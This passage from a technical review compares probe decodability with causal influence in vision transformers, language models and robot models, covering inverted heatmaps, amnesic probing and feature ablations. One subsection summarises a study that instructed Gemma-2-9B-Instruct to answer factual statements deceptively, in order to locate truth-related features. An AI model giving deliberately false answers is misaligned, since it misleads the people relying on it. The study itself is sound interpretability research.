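*FlowCut* (2025), by contrast, infers from attention patterns in vision encoders that the class token acts as a relay, collecting information from distant patches and passing it on to the image tokens. If the classifiers in the shuffling test depended heavily on such a relay, early shuffling would have sent misleading information to the image tokens and lowered accuracy. The attention-blocking test by Vilas and colleagues also counts against such a relay. The loss of 5.59 points in Ghiasi and colleagues' experiment is still consistent with the class token playing a smaller relay role.

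### What early class tokens contribute

The February follow-up weakens the claim that the early information goes unused. The researcher again shuffled the ViT's class tokens at one layer, this time with small images from 200 classes, and then applied the existing probes at every later layer. Probes on the earliest and last layers gave fairly normal results even immediately after the shuffle. In the middle layers, shuffling several layers earlier still lowered probe accuracy. The class tokens in those layers build on earlier ones, but the last layers can restore the correct class from the image tokens.

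Some of this dependence may arise only because residual connections carry the earlier class token forward. After a shuffle, the zebra's class token still contains part of the teapot's, which can cause probe errors even if no later step uses it. In either case, shuffling shows only that the final answer doesn't need the early class information, and the network may still use it.

In a second experiment in the follow-up, the researcher replaced the class tokens that enter layers 8 to 11 of DINOv2 with random ones from a learned distribution, and trained a small nonlinear network to classify the result. In the lower of these layers, the random tokens gathered class information from the image tokens much better than the model's own class tokens did. In the last two layers, the model's own tokens did as well or better. These results suggest that the earlier class tokens are poorly suited to collecting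 evidence, whatever they encode, but the researcher calls them preliminary, and the starting weights favoured some layers over others.

Work on CLIP points to a larger role for the early layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders to reconstruct the output of each MLP in two CLIP models from features of that layer and earlier ones. The final output for the class token drew on features from many layers, while image tokens relied mostly on features from the same layer. Keeping only the contributions of the four most important of the twelve layers preserved accuracy. These findings are compatible with the shuffling results, since a model can use early features without needing them. They also describe the transcoders, which may compute the same output differently than CLIP does.

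Whether information becomes decodable from the class token before the image tokens varies between models. In the counting model, it was easier to decode from the class token than from the object tokens by the middle layers. But in a CLIP ViT-L/14, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that probes for ImageNet classes did worse on the class token than on ordinary image tokens in the middle layers, and better only near the end.

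### Choosing a layer for a map of probe scores

For a model that classifies from a class token, the last layer is the worst place to draw such a map, because its output image tokens no longer affect the decision but may all decode well. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the ViT-B/16's classifier to single image tokens after the last layer, its accuracy averaged 75.75% across positions and was 80.16% at the best one, which is too little variation to rank regions. Models that average their final image tokens are an exception, because they use those tokens to classify.

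Middle layers look like the best compromise, since very early tokens are hard to decode. A low probe score in the middle layers doesn't mean a token is unused, because object tokens with poor scores in the counting study could still change the model's answer. Neither study gives a layer number that would carry over to another model. The class-token experiments suggest that ImageNet classifiers still use information from image tokens in their last few layers, so the useful range may extend to later layers than in the counting model.

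To find the layers at which an object's tokens still affect the answer, a researcher can take a sample of images, replace those tokens with tokens from a matched image without the object, one layer at a time, and note where the effect on the answer fades. Probe scores from later layers shouldn't go into the map. Scores from earlier layers still need a removal or patching test at the same layer, because the timing results compare layers and kinds of token. They don't show whether the tokens that decode best within a layer also matter most.

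The negative result of Vilas and colleagues could also be partly due to timing, if they ordered the removals partly by scores from late layers, for tokens that could no longer affect the answer. Repeating the test separately for each layer would show whether scores from the middle layers predict relevance any better.

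## Decoding tokens with the model's own classifier

Copied information and bad timing would mislead any decoder, but Vilas and colleagues blame the trained probe and prefer to decode image tokens with the model's own final matrix, E. If they are right, a map of E's scores should track importance better than one of probe scores. The removal test that would settle this is still missing, but later work suggests the answer will differ between models.

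### From the logit lens to class embeddings

Class-embedding projection treats an image token as if it were the finished class token. For the vector xᵢ of image token i at any layer, it computes

pᵢ = E · xᵢ,

which gives a score for every class. The multiplication is possible because all tokens have the same length at every layer, and the residual connections make it reasonable, since vectors from different depths may encode a class in much the same way.

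The idea comes from research on language models. These models end in a matrix with one row for each word or word piece in their vocabulary, and normally apply it only after the last layer. The logit lens, a 2020 technique, applies the matrix after every layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. (Logits are the raw scores that go into the softmax.) Early layers often give unrelated words, and later ones converge on the final answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, warns that the lens shows what information a vector holds at one layer, not what the model uses. Later layers may overwrite the top word, and information that the model relies on may never rank first.

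The logit lens also fails on some language models, giving no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The paper adds that even where the logit lens seems to work, a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. Its proposed fix, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer to convert that layer's vectors before the final matrix is applied. This reintroduces a trained component, which Vilas and colleagues wanted to avoid.

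Vision transformers raise a further difficulty because, in models with a class token, E receives only that token during training. A language model's final matrix is trained on every position, since the model learns to predict the next word at each one. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* decodes only class tokens for this reason. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) also applies the classifier to the class token, to find the layer at which the correct class first becomes the top prediction. Other papers do decode patches, including *LookHere* (2024), which studies how vision transformers encode position and compares the identifiability of object patches with that of other patches on 1,000 images.

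### How well E decodes image tokens

Decoding with E takes little compute because it needs only one pass over the images of interest, whereas trained probes also need a pass over the training images.

The average class identifiability of image tokens rose with depth in all seven models that Vilas and colleagues analysed. The table gives the share of last-block image tokens for which E ranked the correct class first, and the share of images with at least one such token.

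| Model | Tokens with the correct class first | Images with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 that averages its image tokens | 52.09% | 98.53% |
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% |
| Version pre-trained on cleaner labels | 78.52% | 95.52% |
| Version with a refinement module | 79.64% | 96.26% |
| Version fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 90.35% | Not reported |

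Random guessing would classify about 0.1% of tokens correctly, or 1% for CIFAR-100, which has only 100 classes. The averaging model has the lowest share of correct tokens but the highest share of images with at least one correct token, so its correct tokens are spread thinly over more images.

These rates show that E is meaningful even for tokens it never received in training. They are weak evidence of importance, since in most of these models the last block's image tokens can no longer affect the answer.

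There is also a gap in the case for E. In a class-token model, an image token affects the answer only after an attention step has transformed it. Let M stand for the matrices that this step applies to each token's vector before adding it to the class token. In the last layer, leaving aside normalisation and the MLP, image token i contributes

aᵢ (e_c · M xᵢ)

to the score of class c, where aᵢ is the attention weight and e_c is the row of E for that class. Class-embedding projection computes e_c · xᵢ, without M. If M preserves the direction that stands for "zebra", the two agree apart from the attention weight. If M reverses it, a stripe token that scores −2 for "zebra" under E raises the final "zebra" score, and one that scores +2 lowers it. E belongs to the model, but the model doesn't use it directly on image tokens.

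### Maps that highlight the background

How often E's maps single out the object is a question that Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli took up in *The Explainability Illusion*, published in October 2026. They used PartImageNet++, a set of photographs with annotated objects, and counted a token as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lay inside the outline. Each token's score was its logit for the true class. For each image they computed two averages:

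S_obj = mean score of the object's tokens

S_bg = mean score of the background's tokens.

The alignment fraction A is the share of images in which S_obj is larger than S_bg. A model counts as aligned if A is at least 66.7%, as inverted if A is below 33.3%, and as "unexplainable" in between. A doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so an image with averages of 1.1 and 1.0 counts as much as one with 4 and 1.

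Of the 25 classifiers tested, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. The table shows some of them, with their accuracy on the same images.

| Classifier | Alignment fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/32, trained with SAM | 14.4% | 89.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% |
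| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model to find weights that still perform well when changed slightly. The two ViT-B/32 models have the same architecture and accuracy, but the object scores higher in nearly every image with one model and usually scores lower with the other. DeiT-B and DeiT-S differ mainly in size, and their scores differ just as much.

Every model tested that matches images with captions was inverted. For these models, the score is the similarity between a projected patch token and a text naming the object, such as "a photo of a zebra". CLIP-B/16 had an alignment fraction of 2.0%. CLIP's training loss compares each image with every caption in the batch. To test whether this loss caused the inversion, Schaffer and colleagues trained a model with a loss that judges each image–caption pair separately. It was still inverted, with an alignment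 fraction of 22.5%. Among 29 models that differed in size and training data, more data and longer training mostly made the inversion stronger.

Differences in vector length don't explain the pattern. In DeiT-S, object and background tokens had similar average lengths (23.06 and 21.54), and comparing only the directions of the vectors gave an alignment fraction of 1.3%. High-norm background tokens don't explain it either, since adding registers raised the fraction from 75.6% to 96.8% in DINOv2-g but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in DINOv2-L. Most of these figures come from the second-to-last layer, but using the last layer didn't change any model's category.

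A single model can also behave differently for different classes. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L, maps for animals were inverted, while maps for other objects were neither aligned nor inverted. In the last layer, maps for other objects were aligned, while maps for animals were not clearly aligned or inverted.

The standard ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are strongly aligned, which agrees with the earlier finding that E decodes the class better from their object tokens than from their background tokens. Ranking ViT-B/32's tokens by E would therefore usually put the object first and would probably beat a random order in a removal test. On DeiT-S, the same ranking would tend to remove the object last in the positive test, although the object should be removed first if the model relies on it.

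### Training on synthetic images

Real models differ in too many ways to isolate what causes the inversion, so Schaffer and colleagues trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial images of 20 by 20 pixels. Each image contained an 8-by-8 object at a random position in random noise, and the object's pixel pattern depended on its class. Patches of 2 by 2 pixels gave a grid of 100 tokens. The contrastive models, which learn to match pairs as CLIP does, received a vector related to the object in place of a caption.

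The setting with the largest effect was the strength of the object's pixel variation relative to the background's:

| Object relative to background | Classifiers tend to be | Contrastive models tend to be |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | Aligned | Inverted |
| About equal | Unexplainable | Aligned |
| Much stronger | Inverted | Inverted |

Some models didn't follow these tendencies. In one contrastive set-up, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced an aligned, an inverted and an unexplainable model. Runs on the same task performed about equally well, so failed training doesn't explain the differences. Both kinds of training could produce either aligned or inverted maps, so the type of loss alone doesn't determine the outcome.

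The synthetic images have an advantage over photographs for studying influence because their background is independent of the object. All the evidence about the class is therefore in the object, and blanking the background removes nothing that an accurate classifier needs. An inverted map of such an image highlights the wrong region, at least if the reader takes it to show which pixels supply the evidence.

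### One classifier, three maps

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a transformer can classify as well as possible and still have an inverted map. Their toy image is a row of N numbers. One number, at a random position, is the object and is drawn from a bell curve that depends on the class. The others are background noise. For each class, the best possible classifier computes the strength of the evidence at each position, adds it up over all positions, takes the logarithm and adds a constant for that class.

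The toy transformer does this with one attention step. Each image token starts with its own evidence for every class, and the class token starts with none. Every token pays equal attention to all tokens, and the value matrix multiplies what it receives by a factor that makes the result α times the total evidence. The residual connection then adds this to the token's old content. For a given class, with u for an image token's own evidence and v for the total,

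class token = αv

image token = u + αv.

Finally, the head divides by α, so the class token gives v whatever α is. Decoding an image token with the same head gives u/α + v. Leave out the logarithm and the constant, which don't change the order of the tokens, and suppose that an object patch provides 6 units of evidence for "zebra" and two background patches provide 1 each. Then v = 8, and the scores are:

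| α | Class token | Object token | Each background token | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 9 | Aligned |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | Inverted |
| 100 | 8 | 8.06 | 8.01 | Nearly flat |

By the theorem, the full model's class token computes the optimal classifier with the same logits for every α > 0 and every α ≤ −1. The expected difference S_obj − S_bg is positive when α > 0 and negative when α ≤ −1, as long as the object differs statistically from the background. The difference in each image shrinks to zero as |α| grows. The theorem excludes values between −1 and 0 because the head might then have to take the logarithm of a negative number.

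Training compares only the model's output with the label. The loss is the same for every value of α, so training does not favor any of them.

Influence doesn't depend on α either. Blanking the object patch, so that its evidence drops to 0, lowers the class token's score from 8 to 2 in every row of the table. Blanking a background patch lowers it from 8 to 7. With α = −1, each image token's decoded score happens to equal the class score that would remain without its patch, so the most influential patch gets the lowest score. Any test that alters only the input and measures the output must give the same result for all three models, because they compute the same function. Their maps differ only because decoding uses the models' internal activations.

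The proof shows that inversion is possible in a good model, but it doesn't explain why DeiT-S is inverted and DeiT-B is not. The toy model has a single attention step and more dimensions than classes, while real models are often narrower. The toy model's head also includes a logarithm, but Schaffer and colleagues show that a linear head allows the same three kinds of map and chooses the same class, though its probabilities are less exact.

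### Object outlines and reversed signs

The results on photographs compare maps with object outlines rather than perturbation tests. If a model relied mostly on an object's surroundings, its map could count as inverted and still correctly show which regions influenced the decision. Such reliance is unlikely to explain a fraction of 1.4% in a classifier as accurate as DeiT-S, but Schaffer and colleagues did not remove any patches to check.

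An inverted map also doesn't mean that a trained probe would do badly. In DeiT-S, the average cosine similarity between a token and the row of E for the true class was −0.23 on the object and −0.02 on the background, so object tokens on average point away from their own class. A probe learns its own weights and can reverse the sign. If every object token were the negative of its class's row, a probe with weights −E would classify the object tokens correctly. Real tokens are more complicated, and whether a probe could use the negative similarity depends on how they relate to the other classes. But a trained probe could plausibly produce a better map for DeiT-S than E does.

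The freedom that Vilas and colleagues object to in trained probes therefore also lets a probe correct for a change of sign or direction. E cannot make this correction because its directions are fixed, and they are the right ones only for the vector that the readout receives. In a class-token model, agreement between E and a token's influence depends on what attention does between the token and the readout, so researchers have to check it in each model.

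### Same features, different heatmaps

A region's importance depends on both what the features contain and the classifier applied to them. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained networks and trained two linear classifiers on the output of each. One used the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The researchers then used the same attribution methods to assign importance to parts of the image for both classifiers.

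Their main measure was the grid pointing game. It joins images of different classes into a grid, asks for a heatmap of one class, and records the share of the positive importance that falls in that class's cell. In a grid of four, a uniform heatmap would score 25%. For ViT-B/16, with the heatmaps of Chefer and colleagues, the results were:

| Pre-training | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, binary | Grid score, cross-entropy | Grid score, binary |
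|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 73.2% | 72.8% | 34% | 50% |
| DINO | 77.2% | 77.6% | 31% | 43% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 48% | 52% |

DINO and MoCo v3 are methods for training without labels. The effect was larger in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the grid score rose from 52% to 92% for a DINO model and from 19% to 51% for CLIP. Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the last layer is trained affects heatmaps more than the choice of pre-training does.

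Not every difference in the transformer results is convincing. Attention rollout, which was also tested, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Those matrices belong to the frozen network, so as described, the heatmap shouldn't depend on the classifier. Its grid score still rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points, which suggests that the evaluation can produce differences of that size. The 4-point gain for MoCo v3 is within that range, but the gains of 16 and 12 points for the other two models are well above it.

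A second measure, the energy pointing game, uses ordinary photographs and records the share of positive importance that falls inside the object's bounding box. For the transformers, this share changed by only −0.7 to +2.3 points. Gairola and colleagues also deleted pixels, starting with the least important, and found that the binary classifiers' predictions were usually more stable. The deletion test is closer to a test of influence, but the classifier changed along with the heatmap, so some of the added stability may come from the classifier.

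They trace part of the problem to the softmax. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

exp(s_c + δ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + δ) = exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

Adding the same vector Δ to the weights of every class produces such a shift, because it adds δ = Δ · h to all scores for an image with features h. This leaves cross-entropy unchanged but affects binary cross-entropy, which penalises high scores for wrong classes. Gairola and colleagues constructed two such classifiers with identical predictions, but their grid scores with layer-wise relevance propagation were 65.7% and 11.9%.

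For example, suppose a patch of grass adds nothing to the scores for "zebra" and "horse". After the shift, it may add 5 to both. A heatmap of the raw "zebra" score now highlights the grass, but removing the grass would lower both scores by 5 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

The same problem could affect the alignment fractions, since they rely on raw scores for the true class. An object token could have a low "zebra" score because it scores low for every class, and "zebra" might still rank first. CLIP could have a similar problem because every caption begins with "a photo of a", so the captions probably share a component. This kind of shift doesn't affect class identifiability, which compares classes within a token, or the gradient map of Vilas and colleagues, which subtracts a token's average support for all classes. Repeating the alignment study with ranks instead of raw scores would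 show how much of the inversion remains.

Shifted weights change a heatmap without changing the classifier's decisions. Two separately trained classifiers can also differ in what their decisions depend on. If removing region i changes the frozen features by dᵢ, the lead of "zebra" over "horse" falls by

(w_zebra − w_horse) · dᵢ,

where w_zebra and w_horse are the classifier's weights for the two classes. The features determine dᵢ, but the classifier determines which parts of it count.

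Suppose the features are one number for stripes and one for savannah, both equal to 1 for a photograph of a zebra. Removing the animal sets the first to 0, and removing the grass sets the second to 0. If a classifier's weights for "zebra" over "horse" are 3 and 0, "zebra" leads by 3 points, as it does with weights of 1 and 2. Removing the grass leaves the lead at 3 with the first set of weights but reduces it to 1 with the second. A probe on the network's image tokens would give the grass the same score in both cases, because the tokens are the same.

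## The same comparison in language, vision-language and robot models

In any neural network, how well a probe can decode information can differ from how much that information influences the output. Language researchers documented this before Vilas and colleagues tested for it on image tokens. With text, researchers can control which information a task requires, which is hard to do with photographs. Newer work on robot models is closer to the question about image regions because it probes and alters the vectors of individual patches.

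### Decoding information that a model has no use for

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some models only on sentence pairs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help distinguish the answers, so these models didn't have to encode it to do the task. They trained other models on the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then trained probes to detect tense in new sentences.

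The probes did about equally well on both kinds of model. In one design, accuracy was 82.93% after ordinary training and 82.79% after past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing. Ravichander and colleagues ran the same test for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural, using four model designs. Holding the property constant never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.7 points in any of the twelve comparisons.

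Much of the information came from word vectors that the models inherited from earlier training. With random word vectors, accuracy for tense in the same design was only about 63%, but it was still the same whether or not tense varied. A vision transformer pre-trained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another could likewise retain information that its final task doesn't require.

These probes were small nonlinear networks, so the results don't strictly concern linear decodability. The main experiments show that a model can encode information that is useless for its training task, but they never altered the tense information in a trained model, so they don't rule out that it affects the model's output.

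### Whether the probe learned the label itself

High accuracy can also reflect what the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving the probe a second, meaningless task. If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define

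selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe gained almost nothing on the real task but could memorise nearly any labelling, which is a good argument for using linear probes.

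*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this control may be a trivial task unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best possible probe only memorises each word's label.

The control doesn't carry over directly to photographs, because words recur between training and test data and photographs normally don't, although positions in the image do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in a related setting. Its probes use a language model's internal vectors to predict whether patching them will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with vectors from early positions, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled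 among vectors at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These probes predict influence instead of a class label. A vision researcher could do the same by patching a sample of image tokens, recording which ones change the answer, and training a probe on those results.

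### Deleting what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words, uses the information that probes find. They train a linear probe for a property and delete the directions it reads from every vector. For one direction w of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h − (w · h)w,

so w · h′ = 0 and the probe has nothing left to read. Because another probe might find the property elsewhere in the vector, they train a new one, delete its directions too, and repeat until probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the edited vectors. The control deletes the same number of random directions.

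Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
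| Named entities | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes detected phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet deleting this information did not harm the model's predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information did much more damage than deleting random directions. When they hid the words to be predicted, deleting information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. Whether a property matters can therefore depend on the input.

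Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance, with a rank correlation of 8.5 (evidently a percentage, or 0.085) and a p-value of 0.871. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only six properties a rank correlation must be close to 0.9 to be significant. The correlation also appears to use the raw drops in word accuracy, which partly reflect how many directions were deleted. For grammatical dependency, random deletion causes most of the damage. Subtracting the random control from each drop raises the correlation to about 0.58, which is still not significant but no longer suggests that the two are unrelated.

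The same method could test the grass token in a photograph of a zebra. A researcher would delete the token's "zebra" direction and keep the rest of its vector. If the answer stayed the same after this but changed when the whole token was dropped, the model would be using information in the token that the probe didn't detect. The probe would have to cover one class at a time, since the rows of a 1,000-class probe can span all 768 dimensions of a Base model's token, and deleting them all could erase the whole vector.

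### Splitting a probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from a probe direction that does affect behaviour and examined which parts of it are responsible. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A direction w in layer 20 separated true from false statements almost perfectly. With a sparse autoencoder, they rewrote the layer's vector h as a sum of feature directions dᵢ with activations fᵢ, so that

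w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(w · dᵢ).

One ranking used only |w · dᵢ|, each feature's alignment with the probe. Another used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.61 expected by chance. A third selection combined alignment with activation to find the features that contribute most to the probe's output.

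| Removed from the vector | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Entire probe direction | 18.1% | Not reported |
| 16 features contributing most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| 16 features ranked high by both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 features with the highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
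| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Alignment does poorly because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. The most successful set of 16 features was chosen using only the probe and the activations, without the model's answers. A probe can therefore help locate what drives behaviour, at least in this case.

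An image token's probe score already includes activations, since it multiplies the probe's weights by the token's actual vector. The failure of pure alignment therefore doesn't explain why the probe scores of Vilas and colleagues failed to predict relevance. Tiwari and colleagues also compare features within one vector rather than tokens within an image, and nearly all their evidence comes from one model, layer and task. When they chose features on half the statements and tested on the rest, the gap between the two groups was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changed for features ranked high by both measures and 8.5% for features favoured only by the probe.

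### Patches in robot models

A world action model controls a robot by jointly predicting future video and the robot's actions. Such models often ignore instructions and repeat the actions they learned for a familiar scene. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, probed the image tokens of these models to test whether the tokens encode which object the instruction names.

A single linear probe, shared across all patches and instructions, predicts whether each patch showing a candidate object belongs to the object named in the instruction. The data contain 515 instructions for 256 scenes, and changing the instruction for a scene changes the labels but not the picture. The probe can therefore succeed only by using information from the instruction that has reached the patch's token, not just the object's appearance.

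Ji and colleagues compared a model that mostly ignored instructions with a version further trained on demonstrations in which the same scene calls for different actions. Probe accuracy, averaged over layers and processing steps, rose from 51.5% to 77.5% (chance is 50%). For OpenWAM, one of the models, the success rate in new scenes rose from 11.05% to 47.76%. Models also tended to succeed more often on instructions with higher probe accuracy.

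This correlation is across instructions, not image regions, and Ji and colleagues say that it doesn't establish causation. A large, clearly visible cup may be easier both to decode and to grasp. They then trained models for decodability directly, by adding linear heads at three layers that had to mark the named object on the image. The training loss was

total loss = original loss + 0.25 × loss of the linear heads.

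They discarded the heads after training, so the robot could not use their predictions. On LIBERO-CF, a set of tasks in which familiar scenes come with new instructions, the results were:

| Model | Success, before → after | Reached the named object, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% → 74.6% | 37.3% → 89.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% → 29.8% | 32.0% → 59.3% |
| OpenWAM | 5.1% → 65.1% | 14.4% → 90.3% |

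These gains show that training for decodability can change behaviour, but not that decodability alone caused the change. The models also learned from the additional loss which object each new instruction refers to, and the loss updated the whole network. A fairer test of decodability would teach the same thing without linear heads on the image tokens. On a separate set of placement tasks, LingBot-VA reached the right destination slightly more often after the training (up from 16.0% to 20.0%), but its success rate fell from 14.4% to 13.2%, apparently because its grasping got worse.

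Interventions on the original models provide better causal evidence. Take a scene with two objects, A and B. Let D_A be the vector of A's tokens minus that of B's when the instruction names A, and D_B the same difference when it names B. Ji and colleagues isolate the effect of the instruction as

I = (D_A − D_B) / 2.

The difference in appearance is the same in D_A and D_B, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Suppose D_A = −3 and D_B = −5 along the direction that determines the robot's choice. Then I = 1, but B still leads by 3 when the instruction names A, because the model's learned preference for B outweighs the instruction. Adding 5I to A's tokens changes the difference to −3 + 5 = 2, so the robot picks A.

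In OpenWAM, strengthening the instruction signal I on the named object's tokens raised success on picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Moving the signal associated with the old preference to the named object raised success to 50.8%. The image tokens therefore contained an instruction signal that could control the robot but was normally too weak to do so. The class token in the counting study's middle layers, which was decodable but ineffective, may also have contained a usable signal that was too weak to affect the output.

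The strength of the intervention limits this conclusion, because Ji and colleagues added 32 times the original signal. In the layer they report in detail, training for decodability made the signal only about four times as long (14.1 instead of 3.4) and largely kept its direction. The intervention shows that the direction can control behaviour when greatly amplified, but the training result suggests that a smaller increase is enough when the rest of the model can adapt to it.

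### One direction as both probe and target

In the robot study, Ji and colleagues probed and altered image tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, instead gave vision-language models only text, so their experiments can't rank image regions. They do compare decodability and influence for exactly the same direction. (Among earlier intervention studies that kept the image in the input, they cite *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* by Neo, Ong and colleagues, from 2025, on how such models process image tokens.)

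For most models, the direction runs from the average vector for visual input to the average vector for text. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to tell navigation puzzles from logic problems using only a vector's position along this direction. They then removed the direction from the model and measured the model's accuracy on both kinds of task, or on a similar pair.

In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the whole vector distinguished the tasks perfectly at all 32 layers, probably because the tasks use different words, so its accuracy couldn't be used to tell which layers matter. The one-dimensional probe was more informative, averaging above 94% accuracy in the first 16 layers and 68.3% in the last 16. Removing the direction at layer 5 had the largest effect, lowering navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raising logic accuracy by 5.6.

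The probe thus identified the half of the network that contains layer 5, the most influential layer, but not the layer itself. Probes on random directions did nearly as well in the early layers, so the agreement may come more from how easy the tasks are to tell apart than from anything special about this direction.

BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images. In the understanding path, the one-dimensional probe reached 70% to 74% in layers 25 to 27, and at layer 27 it clearly outperformed probes on random directions. Removing the direction from this part of the network did not selectively damage spatial reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions instead, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on control tasks. The path contains something the model needs, but these interventions could not separate spatial information from more general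 abilities.

The opposite mismatch appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B. At layer 8, a probe on the selected direction reached only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions, so ranking directions by probe accuracy would have put it near the bottom. Yet removing it there lowered accuracy on a spatial task by 75.7 points and left a control task almost unchanged.

### When the two measures agree

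Decodability and influence on the output agree most clearly when the output should depend on the probed label. A robot can't follow an instruction without locating the named object, and a model asked to judge statements needs some indication of whether they are true. But a tense that stays constant doesn't help a model judge sentence pairs. In BAGEL, the probe's label was the type of task, which the model may not need for solving a puzzle.

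An ImageNet probe meets this condition at the level of the whole image, since it predicts the model's own output. But Vilas and colleagues gave every token the label of its image, whereas the robot probe had to distinguish patches in the same picture. Decodability may therefore track influence more closely when the labels are more local. This is a conjecture, because no experiment here changes only how local the labels are. A researcher could test it using the object outlines in ImageNet-S, by training one probe with the class as the label for object tokens and "none" for background tokens, then repeating the removal test.

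Signal strength may also matter. Features that contributed strongly to the truth probe's output changed more answers than features that were only aligned with the probe, and robots followed instructions more often when the instruction signal was amplified. Unlike class identifiability, raw probe outputs preserve signal strength, but no one has tested whether they predict influence better in a vision transformer.

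Zhang and colleagues propose geometric explanations for the mismatches, including how much of a vector lies along a direction and whether the readable direction matches the one the model uses. They developed these measures on the same few models the measures are meant to explain. Checking whether the two directions match also requires an intervention to find the one the model uses.
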